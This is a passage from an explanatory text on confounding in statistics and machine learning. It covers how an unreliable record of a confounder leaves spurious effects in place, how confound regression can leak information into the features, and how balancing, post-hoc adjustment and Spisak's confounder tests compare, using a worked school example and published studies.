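
a = 2v / (1 + 2v) and b = 2 / (1 + 2v)

The reliability of W is 1 / (1 + v), which gives these coefficients:

| Reliability of the diligence record | v | Coefficient of Portuguese | Coefficient of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The coefficient of Portuguese was 1 without any record of diligence, so a record with 80% reliability, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, leaves a third of the false effect in place. At 50% reliability, the two coefficients are equal because the Portuguese score, which is also diligence plus noise, is then exactly as good a clue to diligence as the school's record.

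A Portuguese score of 2 gets an attribution of 0.67 when the record is 80% reliable, and 1.33 when it is 50% reliable. Both attributions are faithful to the model, but coaching the student in Portuguese would not improve their maths.

More data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. At 80% reliability, a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient would typically run from about 0.19 to 0.48 with 100 students, and from about 0.32 to 0.35 with 10,000. A more flexible model doesn't help either. If the variables are normally distributed, this same straight-line formula gives the best possible prediction, so a neural network would learn it too. Double machine learning would also give a coefficient of a third.

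Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level finds a link that doesn't exist. In the table, the feature and the confounder are measured with equal reliability, and the second column gives the confounder's true correlation with both the feature and the outcome.

| People | Correlation | False links, reliability 0.4 | False links, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
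| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

These rates are lower than the 92% for ice cream because the confounding is weaker and the feature is also noisy. They rise in the large studies because a bigger sample lets the test detect smaller correlations, including false ones. The false correlation behind the 76% is only about 0.015, so the error is likely but small. With strong confounding, the error can be both likely and large. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true correlation after adjustment is 0.01, but studies of 100 people would estimate it at 0.22 on average.

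### Allowing for the noise

If the school knows how noisy its record is, it can correct for the noise. In the second equation above, 1 + v is the variance of W. Subtracting the noise variance, v, leaves 1, the variance of diligence itself. The equation becomes a + b = 2, and the solution is a = 0 and b = 2, as with a perfect record.

The school can estimate v by having two teachers rate every student. If the teachers' errors are independent, the ratings covary only because both reflect real diligence. Their covariance is therefore 1, and the rest of each rating's variance is the noise, v. Structural equation models extend this idea to many variables by treating the confounder as an unrecorded quantity and each record of it as that quantity plus an error.

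Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, such as playing chess or borrowing money. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, for example, which in theory is the same trait in each. The two extraversion scores often seemed to predict behaviour independently of each other in ordinary regressions, but almost never in the structural models.

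The correction needs much more data when the confounder is badly measured. Suppose the confounding is strong and a feature has a modest real effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2 after adjustment. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes about 200 people with a perfect record of the confounder, 400 with a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4.

It also depends on the teachers' errors being independent. If both teachers overrate the diligence of students who speak well, their shared mistake looks like real diligence. The school would then underestimate the noise and correct too little, and it couldn't detect this from the results.

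Often there is only one record and no way to estimate its reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values to find out where the conclusion changes, a form of sensitivity analysis. For the school whose record is really 80% reliable, the coefficient of Portuguese depends on the assumption as follows:

- assumed reliability of 100%: 0.33
- assumed reliability of 90%: 0.20
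- assumed reliability of 80%: 0
- assumed reliability of 70%: −0.33

An analyst who assumes the record is less reliable than it is would conclude that Portuguese harms maths. In this example the data rule out a reliability of 70%, because diligence would then have to explain more than all of the variation in maths scores. Real grades also depend on many other things, so they might not rule it out. When the assumed reliability is too low, the software sometimes fails to find a solution or gives an impossible one, but a wrong assumption doesn't always cause these problems.

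A sensitivity analysis is most useful when the conclusion changes only at implausible values. In the personality data, the two questionnaires' agreeableness scores appeared to predict illegal drug use independently of each other only if their reliability was at least 0.92. Their reliability, estimated from the individual questions, was 0.73 and 0.79, so the data don't support the apparent finding.

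### Subtracting the confounder from the features

Researchers often try to remove a confounder before training a predictive model. The usual method, confound regression, fits a line that predicts each feature from the confounder, then subtracts the prediction from the feature. The model learns from what is left. Unlike double machine learning, confound regression leaves the label unchanged.

With a perfect record of diligence, this again reduces the Portuguese score to e. With the 80% reliable record, the leftover is

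X − 0.8W = 0.2Z + e − 0.8u

which still contains some diligence, and its slope on maths is again a third. Confound regression also removes only differences in averages. If one hospital's scanner gives more variable readings than another's but the same average, subtraction changes nothing, and a flexible model can still recognise the more variable scanner by its extreme values. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, consider the method insufficient for this kind of reason.

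Subtraction can even add information about the confounder. Suppose 50% of people with depression and 52% of people without it answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The answer is almost useless for predicting depression. Confound regression subtracts each group's average, so people with depression end up at −0.50 or 0.50 and everyone else at −0.52 or 0.48. Both groups now average zero, as intended, and a linear model can do little with the remaining difference. But a decision tree can distinguish −0.50 from −0.52 and 0.50 from 0.48, and so separate the two groups perfectly.

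Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named and measured this effect in *Confound-leakage*. To make it as strong as possible, they used the label itself as the confounder. Nobody would do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but subtracting the label from every feature should leave nothing to predict with. On records of bank customers, a small decision tree predicted who would open a term deposit with an AUC of 0.75. After the subtraction, its AUC was 0.98, even though the altered features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

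An increase like this could be legitimate, because removing a confounder can also remove noise that was hiding a real signal. The researchers therefore shuffled each feature among the customers before the subtraction, which destroys any real signal. On the shuffled features, the tree had an AUC of 0.48 without the subtraction and 0.99 with it, so the information must have come from the subtraction.

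Subtracting the label improved the predictions of decision trees in eight of ten standard datasets, those of random forests and small neural networks in seven, and those of another non-linear method in five. Linear models got worse, as expected. When the researchers simulated confounders whose correlation with the label was only 0.2 to 0.8, they found possible leakage in five of the ten datasets.

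Rounded numbers cause the same problem as yes-or-no answers, for the same reason. In one simulation, a feature unrelated to the label still couldn't predict it after the subtraction, but when the researchers rounded the feature to one decimal place before subtracting, it explained 70% of the variation in the label. Skewed features also cause the leak, which grows with the number of features. Something similar happened in the cancer data, where normalisation turned columns of zeros into markers of the cancer type.

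### Speech, depression and ADHD

Hamdan and colleagues' most realistic example concerns attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They had recordings of 126 people and described each person's speech with 6,016 features, partly to find out whether speech alone could support a diagnosis. A random forest using these features had an AUC of 0.71. People with ADHD are often depressed too, so the researchers removed depression scores, age, sex and education from the features. The AUC rose to 0.86, which would make the model much more attractive to a clinic.

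Depression accounted for most of the increase. Adjusting for depression alone gave an AUC of 0.91, and 0.84 when the researchers shuffled the speech features first. The adjustment was meant to remove the influence of depression but instead let the model use it, so the model might diagnose ADHD in people who are only depressed.

The models from before and after the removal shared none of their ten most important speech features, and each model's top features ranked very low in the other. A faithful attribution for the corrected model would point to particular qualities of the voice. Someone who knew that the researchers had removed depression could reasonably take these qualities for signs of ADHD, but much of their value came from the depression scores used in the subtraction.

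Shuffling doesn't always reveal a leak. In another simulation, the feature had no real link to the label, but the subtraction still raised the share of variation explained from 29% to 42%. With shuffled features, the model explained none of the variation. The leak depended on a difference in the feature's distribution between the two confounder groups, and shuffling everyone together erased that difference. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule out leakage with certainty.

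Better accuracy after a correction is still a useful warning that the correction may have leaked information. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions of cognitive test scores after removing sex, age and education, and infers that the removal leaked information. That is plausible, since the study used many features and the confounders were strongly correlated with the scores. But the increase alone is weak evidence of leakage, because the removal may have reduced noise.

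Removing a confounder can also go too far. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) predicted the ages of 9,302 people from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, so a model could learn to detect movement instead of ageing. When the researchers removed movement from the features, the average error rose from 4.8 to 8.2 years, which was worse than the 7.1 years they got by training on shuffled ages. Movement and ageing overlap in the scans, so removing movement also removed much of the information about age.

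### Balancing the data

Another approach is to keep the features unchanged and select which people to include. An analyst can match each patient with a healthy person of the same age, for instance, so that age can't help distinguish the two groups. Matching makes the dataset smaller, as Chaibub Neto (2018) points out in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*. It also needs a good record of the confounder. Among students with identical entries for diligence in the 80% reliable record, those who score one mark higher in Portuguese still score a third of a mark higher in maths on average.

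Chyzhyk and colleagues balance only the test set. Their program repeatedly drops people until the confounder and the outcome are almost unrelated among those who remain. These remaining people form the test set, and the model trains on everyone else. The model may still learn the confounder, but this no longer helps it in the test. For the brain scans, the error on balanced test sets was 5.1 years, compared with 7.3 years when the ages were shuffled. Brain scans therefore do predict age beyond the effect of movement, although subtraction had suggested the opposite.

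They also predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which declines with age. The average error barely changed, from 4.1 points on ordinary test sets to 4.3 on balanced ones. But the error for shuffled scores fell from 6.1 to 4.6, so the model lost almost all of its advantage over chance. Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that age accounts for the whole prediction. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the test sets had only about 120 people and the remaining advantage had a p-value of 0.06.

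Balancing fails when the confounder and the outcome are so closely related that few people are exceptions to the pattern. The program would then pick the same people every time. The researchers checked for this by measuring how much their test sets overlapped. The overlap was 27% to 36%, compared with the 20% that random selection would give.

A less visible problem is that dropping people can leave the easier cases and so inflate accuracy, as Hamdan and colleagues warn. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* tested balancing and confound regression by predicting people's gender from brain scans, with brain size as the confounder, and found that both methods strongly distorted the measured accuracy.

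### Adjusting the predictions

Dinga and colleagues propose training the model on the original features and accounting for the confounder afterwards. The analyst divides the model's performance into a part that the confounder can explain and a part that it can't. Because the features don't change, this step can't leak information into the model.

In the school, a model that uses only Portuguese scores explains 50% of the variation in maths scores. An exact record of diligence explains all of the variation, so Portuguese adds nothing and the analyst correctly concludes that all of the model's performance comes from the confounder. The 80% reliable record explains 80% alone and 83% with the model's predictions, so 3 percentage points of the model's performance appear to be independent of diligence. With a 50% reliable record, 17 points appear to be independent.

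The analyst also has to describe the confounder's effect correctly. If the effect levels off, fitting a straight line would again leave some of it in the supposedly independent part, with no warning. The method also gives only one result for the whole model. The model still uses the confounder, so its attributions don't change and can't be read as explaining the confounder-free part of the performance.

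### Testing what is left

After any of these corrections, an analyst can test whether the predictions still depend on the confounder. A simple correlation between the two isn't enough. If depression is more common among people with ADHD, then even a perfect ADHD detector will give higher scores to depressed people on average. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore asks whether predictions and confounder are related among people with the same true outcome. His partial confounder test has three steps:

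1. Estimate how the confounder depends on the outcome.
2. Shuffle the confounder's values among people many times, in ways that preserve this dependence.
3. Count how often the shuffled values are as closely related to the predictions as the real ones. This share is the p-value.

The test doesn't require retraining the model or assuming how its predictions are distributed. In at least 94% of simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confounder that contributed about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 50 people, it could miss a confounder that contributed 12% in up to half of the simulations, so passing the test means little in a small study. The test also gave too many false alarms when the data were extremely skewed.

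Spisak applied the test to models that predict autism from the brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. Without correction, the predictions depended on the centre. The test found no remaining dependence after confound regression (p = 1.0), but it still found some after COMBAT, a widely used program for removing differences between batches (p = 0.009). Both corrections raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, so the AUC alone would not have distinguished them.

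Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, object to removing every recorded variable as a precaution, and recommend measuring the bias that each set of adjustments causes. Such measurements, like the test above, can show that a model depends on a variable, but they can't settle what to adjust for because they don't show whether the variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider.

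The bias that the partial test checks for is also narrower than confounding in the causal sense. In the school, everyone with the same maths score is equally diligent, so among them the model's predictions can't depend on diligence. The model therefore passes the test, even though diligence produces the entire link between Portuguese and maths scores.

Spisak's full confounder test suits this case better. It assumes that the confounder explains the whole relation between predictions and outcome, and a low p-value counts as evidence against that assumption. With an exact record of diligence, the test would rightly find no such evidence. But if the record were only 80% reliable and there were enough students, the test would give a low p-value and wrongly suggest that the model had learned something besides diligence, the same error as in the ice cream example.

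*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) uses both tests to check whether predictions from brain scans might reflect something other than the brain, and mentions age and sex as the likely confounders. Health studies record age and sex almost without error, so measurement noise hardly affects the result. Noise would matter much more for a confounder such as depression, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.
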